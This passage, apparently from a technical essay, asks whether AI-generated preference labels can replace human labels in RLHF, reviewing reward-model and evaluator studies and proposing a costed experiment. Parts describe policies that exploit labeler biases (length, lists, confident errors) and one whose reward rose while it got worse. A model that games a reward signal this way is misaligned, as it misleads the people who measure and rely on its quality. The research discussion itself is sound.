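Afzali and colleagues, as well as Tao and Li, found that a small labeler that has first learned from human labels can still train a larger policy, but both studies relied mainly on other models to score the results.

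### When the policy catches up with the labeler

As a policy improves, preference labels contain less information about correctness. Suppose it writes two answers to each question and its mistakes are independent:

| Policy's error rate | Both right | One right, one wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| 5% | 90% | 10% | Under 1% |

When both answers are right, the label can only reflect something else, such as length or tone. This happens more often as the policy improves, so the labeler's taste determines more of the labels, even if the labeler spots errors as well as before. This applies to human labelers as well as AI ones. Developers can reduce the problem by using harder questions, but the labeler then has to judge the answers to those questions.

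Labelers can also get worse at spotting errors. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained three AI judges with 8 to 24 billion parameters on answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems. The answers came from older models that solved 17% to 26% of the problems. The judges then had to pick the correct answer from pairs written by newer models, which solved 42% to 50%.

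The researchers trained each judge in three ways, and accuracy fell in all nine cases, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. The largest judge had both the smallest and the largest drop, so size did not reliably protect against the loss. Retraining the judges on answers from the newer models raised their accuracy by 0.3 to 7.6 points. At least part of the loss therefore came from unfamiliar answers, not only from mistakes that were harder to find.

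A developer who uses the same labeler throughout a long training run may see a similar decline. But these judges were small, and the test measured correct answers rather than human preferences. A prompted frontier model might adapt better.

Lee and colleagues found that the policy can improve over SFT even when it and the labeler start from the same checkpoint and are equally capable. But this improvement doesn't show that AI labels work as well as human labels.

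### When people are the weaker judge

The 2023 Google result is a poor guide to training a frontier model. Its main labeler was much stronger than the policy, and its annotators only had to compare short summaries or everyday dialogue. A frontier developer may have no stronger model to use as a labeler, and its annotators may be unable to check the policy's answers. Human and AI labels could both get worse then, and there is no reason to expect them to do so at the same rate.

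The TREC study of cited passages suggests that people may already be weaker judges than AI on some factual questions. Jin and colleagues' annotators may also have been at a disadvantage, because all three had research interests in computer science but the questions covered subjects from across the university. On questions far from their field, they may have had to rely on clarity and detail, which an AI labeler can judge just as easily. This could explain some of the high agreement.

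Experts still seem to know more than the models about business decisions. For 33 of the EuroExec questions, the person who wrote the question also wrote an answer. Two other experts, who didn't know where the answers came from, ranked the human answer first 74% of the time. The human answers met the researchers' standard for solving the task 92% of the time, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, met it 57% of the time on the full set of questions. This second comparison favors the human answers because the people who wrote them also wrote the grading checklists.

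Each expert needed about five hours to grade six answers to one question, or about 20 minutes for each of the 15 possible pairs. At that pace, experts would need about 33,000 hours to label 100,000 pairs. Developers would probably use less qualified annotators for most of the data, and those annotators are more likely than experts to be weaker judges than the AI labeler.

Human and AI labels could appear equally good even when neither labeler can follow the policy's work. For example, human annotators and an AI labeler might both miss a subtle error in a legal argument and prefer the more confident answer. Policies trained on either set of labels would learn to make that error, and human evaluators who also miss it would rate the two policies about the same.

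## How parity should be measured, and by whom

A tie between two policies is only as informative as the judgments behind it. Those judgments are expensive to collect, but the evidence suggests that the AI labeler's agreement rate and the reward model's accuracy are poor substitutes because they don't reliably predict which policy people prefer.

### From agreement to accuracy

Lee and colleagues set their labeler's 78% agreement with people beside an estimate of 73% to 77% between people. The figures look close, but a small gap in agreement can reflect a larger gap in accuracy. As with the Chinese answers, assume that every pair has one right answer and that labelers make mistakes independently. If two people agree on 74.5% of pairs and each is right with probability *a*, then

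$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.745, \quad \text{so} \quad a = 0.85$$

If an AI labeler is right with probability *b* and agrees with one of these people on 78% of pairs, then

$$0.85\,b + 0.15\,(1-b) = 0.78, \quad \text{so} \quad b = 0.90$$

On these assumptions, the AI labeler makes 10 mistakes per 100 pairs and a person makes 15.

The inference fails if the AI labeler and the person tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the AI labeler is right on only 83% of pairs, which is worse than the person. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on 2.6% of pairs and they would agree on 73%. If both favor long answers, and this makes both wrong on 5% of pairs, they agree on 78%. So a labeler that agrees with a person on 78% of pairs could be better or worse than that person.

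Mistakes can also overlap because some pairs are harder than others. In an extreme case, everyone is right on half the pairs and guesses on the other half. Two people then agree on 75% of pairs, and each is right on 75%, although the formula would estimate their accuracy at 85%. Even a perfect labeler would agree with a person on only 75%. An AI labeler that agreed with the person on 78% would have to share some of the person's wrong guesses.

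The Google comparison has a further problem because the 78% comes only from pairs on which the annotator felt confident, while the estimate for people apparently covers the whole dataset. If annotators were right on 95% of these easier pairs, 78% agreement would mean that the AI labeler was right on about 81% of them, which would be clearly worse.

### Do reward-model tests predict the policy?

The next shortcut is to train a reward model and test it on human labels that it hasn't seen. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, checked whether this test predicts what people think of the finished policy. They had Llama 3.1 8B write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and had nine reward models score the responses. They used each reward model's scores to train a separate copy of Llama with DPO, then put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, a public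 site where users vote between two anonymous chatbots.

After 12,190 votes, the best policy had a rating of 1216 and the worst 1172, while the Llama model they started from had 1178. Four of the nine policies were no better than the original Llama. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated policy.

The best predictor of these ratings was a reward model's accuracy on a separate set of 16,038 human votes, with a correlation of 0.77. Because there were only nine policies, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.2 to 0.95. The correlation would probably be lower on new data, since Frick and colleagues compared many predictors and this one did best. Scores on the original RewardBench, the main reward-model test at the time, correlated negatively with the ratings. The researchers had chosen reward models that already did well on RewardBench, so the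 scores may have been too similar to predict much.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) introduces a harder test and compares its scores with results from two uses of a reward model, picking the best of 16 responses from a fixed model and training a policy with PPO. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) studies AI labelers that write out their reasoning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) reports training four small policies with 13 reward models each.

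| Study | Use of the reward model or AI labeler | Judge of the result | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | DPO | People | 0.77 |
| Malik and colleagues | Picking the best of 16 responses | Standard benchmarks | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | PPO | Standard benchmarks | Low |
| Lai and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Standard benchmarks | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Shang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Another reward model | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

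A reward model's accuracy predicts results well when the model is only used to choose among existing responses, but much less well when a policy learns from its rewards through reinforcement learning, as Google's policies did.

One reason is that better reward models stop producing better policies. In the PPO runs, the starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks, and reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all raised that average to about 60. This complicates the Google result, because labels of different quality can produce equally good policies if the policy can't make use of the better ones. A larger policy or a harder task might reveal the difference.

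The reward model also has to suit the policy. Malik and colleagues found that some of their highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy when the two came from different base models. A fair comparison of human and AI labels therefore needs reward models with the same starting point. The Google study did not have this for summaries.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Lai and colleagues compared two AI labelers, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, that scored within a point of each other on three accuracy tests. They used each to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse, even though its reward kept rising.

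The researchers think the difference lies in the labelers' reasons. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly and gets two replies, one sympathetic and one clinical. A labeler correctly picks the sympathetic reply, but the reason it gives is that the reply's bulleted list is easier to scan. A policy trained on such judgments could learn to write lists without becoming more sympathetic. On one test, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with an unsound reason, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

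When Lai and colleagues counted a choice as correct only if the reason was sound too, the correlation between the labeler's accuracy and the policy's performance rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. These figures are probably too high. They come from a handful of labelers, so one collapsed policy has a large effect, and Gemini 3 Pro checked the reasons against reference explanations it had written itself. Still, policies trained by two labelers with the same agreement rate can clearly perform very differently.

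Shang and colleagues give a reason why a *less* accurate reward model can sometimes train a better policy. In their analysis, each training step raises a response's score within the policy in proportion to two things: how often the policy already writes it, and how far its reward exceeds the policy's average. Suppose the policy writes an excellent response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 20% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.62. The push on each of the better responses is then

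$$\text{excellent: } 0.01 \times 1.62 \approx 0.016, \qquad \text{mediocre: } 0.20 \times 1.42 \approx 0.284$$

The mediocre response gets a push more than 17 times as strong, so it soon crowds out the others. By then the average reward is close to 0.8 and the policy almost never writes the excellent response, so progress nearly stops. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre response −1 would get the policy to the excellent response sooner, even though an accuracy test would count that score as a mistake.

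This may be why Lee and colleagues got a better policy from the less accurate of two reward models, though nobody has checked. Shang and colleagues tried a measure of accuracy that ignores mistakes unlikely to affect training. It usually predicted better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlations stayed below 0.4. The rewards they treated as true came from another reward model, so the results could differ with human judgments. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of how well reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports a significantly higher correlation with trained policies than other benchmarks.

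Accuracy can still rule out very bad labels. In the PPO runs, the reward models with the lowest scores produced worse policies. But no test of a reward model can show that human and AI labels are equivalent, so researchers need to train the policies and have someone judge them.

### When the evaluator shares the labeler's taste

An AI evaluator can compare thousands of responses for a few dollars, but it may reward the biases that the policy learned from the AI labeler. In the earlier example, people are evenly split between a long and a short response, but the AI labeler's slight preference for the long one leads the policy to write it 92% of the time. A policy trained on human labels would write it half the time.

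In 46% of comparisons between the two policies, only the AI-trained policy's response is long, and in 4%, only the human-trained policy's is. In the other half, the lengths match and either policy is equally likely to win. People would split 50–50 overall. But if an AI evaluator has the labeler's slight preference for long responses and must name a winner, it may pick the long response whenever there is only one. The AI-trained policy would then win 71% of comparisons.

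A shared weakness can also hide a real difference. If an AI labeler can't detect that a video's segments are out of order, an evaluator from the same family probably can't either. It would rate two video generators as tied even if viewers could easily tell which was better.

Using an evaluator from another model family should reduce the preference for familiar text, but models from different families may both favor lists or flattery. Malik and colleagues found that reward models also slightly favor responses from the language model they were built on. The Google study's human evaluations are few but unusually valuable, because most later comparisons of human and AI labels relied on an AI evaluator or a reward model to pick the winner.

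An evaluator that is weaker than the models it judges can even rank them in the wrong order. Suppose the evaluator answers 84 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 84 right plus 2 more, and model B gets the same 84 right plus 8 more. If we grade both models against the evaluator's answers, A scores 98 and B scores 92, because a model loses a point for each question that it gets right and the evaluator gets wrong.

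*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this reversal happens whenever the models are right on everything the evaluator gets right. It also shows that an evaluator with 85% agreement can misstate a model's score by up to 15 points in either direction. Competing models often differ by only a few points.

### How far human judgments can stretch

Researchers can correct an AI evaluator with a random sample of human judgments, much as debiased DPO corrects AI labels. The number of human judgments again limits how precise the result can be. Dorner and colleagues prove that even with unlimited AI verdicts, the best possible correction multiplies the value of each human judgment by at most

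$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the human and AI verdicts. A correlation of 0.5 gives a factor of 1.33, so 750 human judgments do the work of 1,000. Their main result is that the factor can't exceed 2 if the evaluator is no more accurate than the model it judges. In other words, the AI verdicts can save at most half of the human judgments.

To see why, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the evaluator is right about 900 of those answers. The evaluator makes 100 mistakes, as many as there are wrong answers to find. How useful it is depends on which mistakes it makes:

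| The evaluator's 100 mistakes | Answers it marks wrong | How many really are wrong | Human judgments needed to match 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are false alarms | 200 | 100 | 556 |
| Half false alarms, half missed errors | 100 | 50 | 802 |
| All are missed errors | 0 | None | 1,000 |

In the best case, half of the answers the evaluator marks wrong are right, so people still have to find out which ones. As wrong answers become rarer, the best-case saving approaches one half but never reaches it. In the worst case, the evaluator approves every answer and provides no information, yet its agreement rate is still 90%.

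The limit applies when people judge a random sample and each verdict is yes or no. Dorner and colleagues found a similar limit when the evaluator gives probabilities instead. The limit is looser if judging is easier than doing the task. For example, an evaluator that makes half as many mistakes as the model could cut the number of human judgments needed by a factor of up to 4. Choosing which responses people judge might also help a little, but in their experiments it rarely reduced the number of judgments by more than half.

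In practice, the savings were often smaller than the theory allows. Dorner and colleagues tested AI evaluators on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the savings factor exceeded 2 only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, the factor for GPT-4's verdicts sometimes approached 2 but never reached it. In earlier work, other groups rarely found a factor above 1.5.

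A parity test doesn't quite meet the condition for the theorem. When two policies are about equal, each wins around 50% of comparisons, while the evaluator may agree with people on 78%. Its accuracy is then higher than the policy's score. But we can still calculate the factor. If the evaluator's mistakes favor neither policy, the correlation is twice the agreement rate minus 1:

| Agreement with human votes | Correlation | Value of each human judgment |
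|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.40 | 1.19 |
| 78% | 0.56 | 1.46 |
| 85% | 0.70 | 1.96 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 2.78 |

An AI evaluator would therefore have to agree with human votes on more than 85% of comparisons to halve the number of human comparisons needed. People often agree with one another less than that. With an evaluator at 78% agreement, a researcher who needed 1,000 human comparisons would still need about 690. Researchers also can't assume that a correction measured on one policy works for another, because an evaluator that overrates long answers will make larger errors on a policy that writes more of them.

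### What human evaluators miss

Human evaluators have biases of their own. On summaries, length alone accounted for more than half of each Google policy's lead over the SFT model. Formatting also affects human votes. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Chatbot Arena ratings for style, a reward model's accuracy on human votes predicted the ratings slightly less well, while its accuracy at picking correct answers predicted them as well as before. A reward model trained on human votes therefore probably learns, in part, to reward presentation.

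People also miss errors, especially in fluent text. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a Reddit user who bought a computer for 5,000 kroner and a monitor for about 2,000 asks about an argument with their mother. The RLAIF summary says the "gaming-PC" cost 7,000. The RLHF summary gets the prices right but says the mother requires permission for purchases over 2,000 kroner, when the post says only that the user has to tell her. Lee and colleagues present both summaries as better than the SFT summary, and they probably are, but an evaluator who reads quickly could easily miss both errors.

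A win rate can hide a large difference in factual error rates. Suppose policy A makes a factual error in 10% of its responses and policy B in 20%, and they are otherwise equally good. In 18% of comparisons only B's response has an error, and in 8% only A's does. If evaluators always noticed the error and chose the other response, and otherwise chose at random, A would win 55% of the time. If they noticed only 30% of the errors, A would win 51.5%.

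One policy could make twice as many factual errors as the other, and the difference would still fall within the Google study's margin of error of about 4 points. Having three people vote on each comparison would help if they missed different errors, but not if they all missed the same ones. Dorner and colleagues point out that their theorem covers any cheap judge, including poorly instructed people, so hiring crowd workers instead of experts can run into the same limit as using an AI evaluator.

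### Measures that don't depend on taste

A program can check some outcomes regardless of whether anyone likes the response, such as whether code passes its tests, a math answer matches the known solution, or a response follows an instruction like a word limit. Frick and colleagues used checks like these to build pairs with one correct and one incorrect response from the same model. A baseline that judged responses by their verbosity picked the correct one only 46% of the time, so padding gives no advantage on these pairs.

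The same test shows why an AI evaluator can't replace such checks. Claude 3.5 picked the correct response 68% of the time with one prompt and 59% with another. Newer models would probably do better, but a program that runs the code doesn't depend on how someone words a prompt.

Chat preference scores can rise while results on checkable tasks get worse, so a researcher who looks only at preferences can miss the decline. In one of Lai and colleagues' experiments, training with an AI labeler raised a policy's score on WildBench, a chat benchmark that AI models grade, from 72.8 to 84.3. Its score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 67.6 to 58.3. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so chance may explain part of the drop, but the policy also got worse on the 2024 problems and on a coding test.

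Automatic checks have gaps too. Shang and colleagues note that math checkers usually ignore the steps behind an answer and can misread its format, while code can pass a limited set of tests and still be wrong. These gaps affect a comparison of human and AI labels less than a shared taste would, as long as neither policy has learned to exploit them.

A post has no single correct summary, but researchers can still count a summary's errors. They can give checkers the post and the summary, hide which policy wrote the summary, and ask them to mark every statement that the post doesn't support. This would catch the invented age in one of the RLHF summaries, and it would give no credit for length or smooth prose. With 500 summaries from each policy, error rates of 10% and 20% would be easy to tell apart if the checkers caught most of the errors.

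Researchers could also have people read only the summary and answer questions about the post. This would penalize summaries that avoid errors by leaving out the main point. Both policies would need the same length limit, since a longer summary can include more answers.

None of these measures shows whether people enjoy a response or find its tone helpful. To learn that, researchers still have to ask the people who will use the model, and an AI evaluator can help only to a limited extent.

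## An experiment that would test replacement

Training separate policies on human and AI labels for the same pairs, at several dataset sizes, could show whether AI labels remain as effective as human ones as the data grows. The experiment would need far more human labels than the Google study, and enough repeated training runs to distinguish a real difference from random variation between seeds.

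### One pool of pairs, three dataset sizes

For each task, researchers would collect a million pairs of responses and have both a person and an AI labeler judge every pair. They would then form nested subsets of 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million pairs. Two policies trained on the same subset, one with human labels and one with AI labels, would share the same prompts and responses, so only the labels and chance could make them differ.

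Three tasks would cover most of the disagreement: summarizing Reddit posts, everyday chat, and explaining code. The first would repeat the Google experiment. In everyday chat, people often have good reasons to prefer different answers. Programmers can check the content of code explanations, where AI judges have agreed with people less than people agree with one another.

Larger subsets should have more prompts, not more pairs per prompt. Aouad and colleagues did this by adding prompts in a fixed order. The Reddit data can't supply a million prompts, because Lee and colleagues count only 123,000 posts and about 5% of those are held out, but nine pairs for each remaining post would be enough to reach a million pairs.

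The study also needs two labelers, a leading general-purpose model and one with about 8 billion parameters, and two policies, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. Small labelers of different sizes seem too similar to be worth adding. Afzali and colleagues trained labelers on human preferences and found that one with 0.5 billion parameters agreed with people on 62.5% of pairs, while one with 7 billion agreed on 65.7%. Labelers that learn only from a prompt can differ much more by size, as Google's did, so it is worth keeping both the leading model and the 8-billion-parameter one.

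Crossing three tasks, three dataset sizes, two labelers and two policies gives 36 combinations. With six kinds of training data, that makes 216 conditions, or 1,080 training runs at five runs each. Most of these can go:

| Training data | Task | Pairs | Policy | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human label per pair | All | All sizes | 8B, plus 32B for chat at 100,000 and 1 million | 11 |
| AI labels, leading model | All | All sizes | 8B, plus 32B for chat at 100,000 and 1 million | 11 |
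| AI labels, 8B labeler | Chat | 100,000 | 8B and 32B | 2 |
| Majority of three human labels | Chat | 10,000 and 100,000 | 8B | 2 |
| Human labels with random flips | Chat | All sizes | 8B | 3 |
| AI labels corrected with 10,000 human ones | Chat | 100,000 and 1 million | 8B | 2 |
| The AI labeler's own answers | All | 100,000 prompts | 8B | 3 |
| Human or AI labels, with reinforcement learning | Chat | 1 million | 8B | 2 |

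This leaves 36 conditions. Human labels are the same whichever AI labeler the study uses, so the study first drops the duplicate human-label conditions. It uses only one dataset size for the small labeler, because training both policies on that labeler's labels is enough to separate the effect of its size from that of the gap between labeler and policy. Most of the controls use chat, where human and AI labels are likely to differ in taste as well as accuracy. The study could therefore miss a bias that appears only in other settings, such as with a small labeler on code.

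Every condition that trains on preference labels, except the last two, uses DPO because it requires less compute. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates new responses during training, so it may exploit a bias that it would not exploit under DPO.

### Separating noise, bias and copying

Majority labels show how much the random errors in single human labels matter. Suppose each person is right on 85% of pairs and people make mistakes independently. The majority of three is then right on 94%:

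$$0.85^3 + 3 \times 0.85^2 \times 0.15 \approx 0.94$$

By the earlier formula for random flips, one majority label is worth about 1.6 single labels but costs three times as much, so a developer would do better to label more pairs once each. However, if AI labels beat single human labels and only tie with majority labels, their advantage probably comes from consistency rather than better judgment.

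To separate noise from bias, researchers randomly flip some of the human labels, so that errors are as common as in the AI labels but don't systematically favor one kind of response. If the policy trained on AI labels performs worse than the one trained on the partly flipped human labels, random error can't be the reason.

It's easy to flip too many human labels. Suppose a person is right on 85% of pairs and the AI labeler on 80%. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 29% of pairs. Flipping 29% of the human labels would leave only 65% of them right, because some were already wrong, and the comparison would strongly favor the AI labels. Flipping 7% would leave 80% right, matching the AI labeler's accuracy and making the comparison fair.

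To find the correct rate for flipping labels, researchers can have a panel of nine people judge each of 2,000 pairs per task, then check how often single human labels and AI labels match the panel's majority. They should do this separately for close and clear pairs, since flipping the label on a clear pair does more damage than flipping it on a close one. If the AI labeler matches the panel more often than a single person does, the researchers don't need to flip any labels, because the ordinary human labels are already noisier.

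Flipping a small share of the labels may make no visible difference, since Shen and colleagues saw little loss of accuracy until they had flipped 30% to 40% of them. If a policy trained on the partly flipped labels is as good as one trained on the originals, noise is a poor explanation for any visible shortfall in the policy trained on AI labels.

The corrected mixture uses debiased DPO to combine the AI labels with human labels on 10,000 of the same pairs. Another condition uses the 10,000 human labels alone, a comparison that Xia and colleagues did not include in their tests.

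Other mixtures might work better. Liu and colleagues used human-verified labels to guide the AI labelers. Lee and colleagues suggest training on AI labels first, then collecting human labels on responses from the resulting policy. Each method would need its own conditions, so a first study should probably test only one.

The last control tests Sharma and colleagues' argument that RLAIF may be a roundabout way of copying a stronger model. The AI labeler writes an answer to each of 100,000 prompts, and the policy learns to imitate those answers. If this policy clearly beats the ones trained on human and AI labels, a developer with access to such a labeler needs neither kind of label for that task.

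### Keeping the comparison fair

All policies of the same size should start from the same SFT checkpoint, and so should the reward models. When Lee and colleagues chose a separate starting point for each summary reward model, accuracy rose by 0.6 points with human labels and 1.2 points with AI labels.

Each condition also gets the same amount of tuning, say six combinations of learning rate and KL penalty. Six is a compromise, since Lambert recommends trying ten learning rates on a new base model. The penalty has to vary because larger datasets can support more drift from the starting policy.

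In the human-label conditions, people would choose the best of the six by comparing sample responses. In the AI-label conditions, the AI labeler would choose, because a developer who had given up human labels would have no other option. For the same reason, researchers should write the AI labeler's prompt without looking at any human labels. Google did look at human labels when writing its prompt.

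Fixed response pairs become outdated as the policy changes, but if every policy generated its own new pairs, the conditions would no longer share the same responses. The experiment therefore uses new pairs that all conditions share. Half of each subset comes from the starting policy. For the other half, the researchers train two preliminary policies, one on human labels and one on AI labels, and sample equally from both. People and the AI labeler judge the new pairs, and every final policy trains on them.

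The preliminary policies should learn only from the first half of the 10,000-pair subset. Otherwise, the subset's responses would reflect labels it isn't supposed to include. However, a policy trained on a million pairs will drift much further than the preliminary ones, so a single refresh may not be enough.

### How large a gap to expect

Before fixing a margin for parity, it helps to know how much damage a bias could do. Suppose a policy trained on 10,000 human labels beats the SFT model 70% of the time, which under Bradley-Terry means a reward lead of 0.85. If the lead grows with the square root of log *M*, as Aouad and colleagues found, it reaches 0.95 with 100,000 labels and 1.04 with a million. These would be the win rates of the policy trained on AI labels against the one trained on human labels:

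| Errors in the AI labels | 10,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 1 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more harmful than those in the human labels | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| An extra quarter of labels flipped at random | 48.3% | 48.5% | 48.7% |
| A bias that stops all progress after 10,000 pairs | 50.0% | 47.5% | 45.3% |

Random flips lower the win rate by less than 2 points, and this loss shrinks as the dataset grows. The loss from the bias grows with more data, but even when extra AI labels are useless, the policy trained on them wins 45.3% of comparisons. That is only 4.7 points below an even split, so a margin of 3 points is a better choice than 5, which would count this policy as equal.

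The figures are rough because the formula has not been tested on human labels. If gains follow log *M* instead, the last figure falls to 39.6%. A policy that exploits the bias could do even worse.

### How many comparisons

An equivalence test with a 3-point margin has to rule out both a win rate of 47% or lower and one of 53% or higher. At 5% significance, this means that the 90% confidence interval must fit between 47% and 53%. The number of comparisons needed is

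$$n = \frac{0.25 \times (1.645 + 1.645)^2}{\delta^2}$$

where δ is the margin as a fraction, 0.03 in this case. The first 1.645 comes from the significance level. The second comes from 90% power, which is a 90% chance of passing when the two policies really are equal.

| Margin | Independent comparisons |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,080 |
| 3 points | 3,010 |
| 2 points | 6,760 |

If the true win rate is 49%, the chance of passing with 3,010 comparisons drops to about 70%. The comparisons also have to be independent, so each should use a new prompt.

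Evaluations on small samples can also rank policies in the wrong order. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed reinforcement learning runs, describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when the number of samples grew from 36 to 500.

### How many training runs

The study also has to repeat the training with new seeds. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of *s* points, the number of runs needed for each kind of label is

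$$k = \frac{2 s^2 \times (1.645 + 1.645)^2}{\delta^2}$$

with δ now in percentage points. For a spread of 2 points and a margin of 3, this gives 9.6, so 10 runs per kind of label.

That figure assumes perfect ratings. With real ones, the two sources of error add up:

$$\frac{2 s^2}{k} + \frac{2500}{n} \le \left(\frac{\delta}{3.29}\right)^2$$

With 10 runs, variation between runs accounts for nearly all the allowed error, so the study would need about 79,000 comparisons to pass. With 20 runs, it would need about 5,800.

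The 2-point spread is an assumption, and published figures are mostly lower. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) repeats DPO training with three seeds. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) does the same for reinforcement learning on code, and *MLToolBench* (2026) for agents that develop machine-learning models.

| Source | Training | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
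| *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* | DPO | 0.3 to 0.5 points |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | Reinforcement learning, 32B | Below 0.5 points |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | Reinforcement learning, 7B | About 0.7 to 1.0 points |
| *MLToolBench* | Reinforcement learning, 35B | 0.6 to 1.0 points |

If the standard deviation between runs is 1 point, five runs per kind of label and 5,800 comparisons would be enough for a 3-point margin. But a standard deviation estimated from only three runs is very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval extends from about half the estimate to more than six times it, so a reported 0.5 points could really be 3.

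All three sources also report benchmark scores rather than win rates, which measure how often people prefer a policy's responses. Win rates may vary more between seeds, since a slight change in tone can affect every response. DPO may be steadier than other methods, though. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), which repeats five training recipes with three seeds, reports that DPO generally reduced sensitivity to the seed.

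The error bars in many papers measure the uncertainty in evaluating a single trained policy, not the variation between training runs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports a win rate of 16.8% for a DPO policy, with a standard error of 1.3. That standard error comes from AlpacaEval's standard evaluation of one policy, so it doesn't show what a second training run would have scored. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares the two kinds of error for its own models and finds that variation between training runs was about twice as large as the usual error bar.

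Pairing the runs could reduce the number needed. Each human-label run would share its seed, starting checkpoint and data order with one AI-label run, and researchers would analyze the difference within each pair. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) compares DPO with its SFT starting point in this way across five seeds. One of its scores rose by an average of 0.089, with a standard deviation of 0.010. If the scores of paired runs had a correlation of 0.5, the experiment would need half as many runs as it would without pairing. The correlation could be much weaker here, because policies trained on different labels may diverge quickly.

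The comparison has to count every run, including the bad ones. Lambert advises developers to train with several seeds to get the strongest model, which makes sense for a product but would be misleading in a comparison. With a spread of 2 points, the best of 10 runs is typically 3 points above the average, as much as the whole margin. *MLToolBench* uses a better rule for research. It evaluates the final checkpoint of every run, without choosing a seed or checkpoint by its test results.

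Five runs per condition is a reasonable start. If the first few conditions show a spread near 2 points, the researchers should do 20 runs in the most important conditions or accept a wider margin.

### What it would cost

The full study needs about 3.4 million human judgments. Of these, 3 million are single labels, 200,000 are extra votes for the majority labels and 54,000 are for the panels. The rest come from 31 head-to-head comparisons between policies, at 5,800 judgments each.

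A reduced version would keep only the chat task and the 8B policy. It would drop the majority labels, the small labeler and reinforcement learning, leaving 12 conditions and about 1.1 million human judgments.

| | Full study | Reduced study |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 36 | 12 |
| Training runs, after tuning | 180 | 60 |
| Human judgments at $0.67 | $2.3 million | $0.7 million |
| Human judgments at $1 | $3.4 million | $1.1 million |
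| Human judgments at $10 | $34 million | $11 million |
| AI labels at 1 cent | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| Computing | $1.7 million | $0.4 million |

The lowest price for human judgments is Google's 2023 estimate, and the other two prices cover most of Lambert's range for 2026. Prices also depend on where the annotators work. In *HRLAIF* (2024), three human votes on a pair cost ¥6.3, or roughly 30 US cents per vote. At that price, the cost of the full study's human judgments would fall to about $1 million.

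The computing figures are much rougher. Lambert quotes the Olmo 3 developers, who needed about 18 hours to sweep DPO learning rates on a 32B model, using 64 GPUs per job. If the jobs ran side by side, each took up to 1,150 GPU-hours. The estimate assumes that training on 100,000 pairs takes this much computing, scales the figure with dataset and policy size, and uses prices of $2.50 per GPU-hour and $10,000 per reinforcement learning run. It includes six tuning runs per condition but not developing a training recipe. Lambert says that can easily take 10 to 100 times the computing of the final runs, so the study should use a recipe that already works.

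Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that a typical contract for human data costs about $500,000, and that the buyer throws out much of the first batches of labels while settling the instructions. Contracts often limit what the buyer can release, so researchers who want to publish the pool would have to negotiate permission first.

Stopping at 100,000 pairs would save far more than dropping tasks, but the experiment could then miss a serious bias in the AI labels. By the estimates above, even a bias that made every AI label after the first 10,000 useless would cause a loss of only 2.5 points at that size, which is less than the margin.

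### Rules to fix in advance

The researchers should decide what each result would mean before they see any of them:

| Result | Position it supports |
|---|---|
| At 1 million pairs, the 90% interval for the AI-trained policy's win rate against the human-trained one stays above 47% on all three tasks | Full replacement |
| The human-trained policy's lead grows between 10,000 and 1 million pairs, and the AI-trained policy also loses to the one trained on equally noisy human labels | Human labels as the standard |
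| AI labels alone fall behind, but the corrected mixture stays within 3 points of a million human labels and beats both AI labels alone and 10,000 human labels alone | Mixing the two |

Full replacement doesn't require strict equivalence. If AI labels train a better policy, that supports replacement too, so only the lower limit matters.

The change in the gap between the two policies as the dataset grows is more informative than the gap at any one size. If a bias stops the policy trained on AI labels from improving after 10,000 pairs, it misses 4.7 points of improvement by a million pairs. The test for a growing lead would detect this about 98% of the time, while a test for whether the human-trained policy leads by more than 3 points at a million pairs would detect it only about 60% of the time.

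If the gap is inside the margin but clearly widens with more data, the result would support replacement up to a million pairs but not beyond. A gap that stays constant or narrows would suggest random errors.

The main claim should rest on a few tests. If AI and human labels are equal and each test has a 90% chance of passing, the chance of passing all nine tests, one for each combination of task and dataset size, is only 39%. With three tests, one per task at a million pairs, the chance of passing them all is 73%. The researchers can report the other results with confidence intervals and no pass-or-fail verdict.

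The result may also differ by task. If AI labels pass the test on summaries but fail it on code, developers should replace human labels only for summaries.

The study needs a separate rule for comparing labels at equal cost. At a cent per AI label and a dollar per human label, $10,000 buys a million AI labels or 10,000 human labels, and the study would train policies on both sets. If AI labels produce worse policies at equal numbers but better ones at equal cost, a small developer should still buy them, though a company that can afford a million human labels might not.

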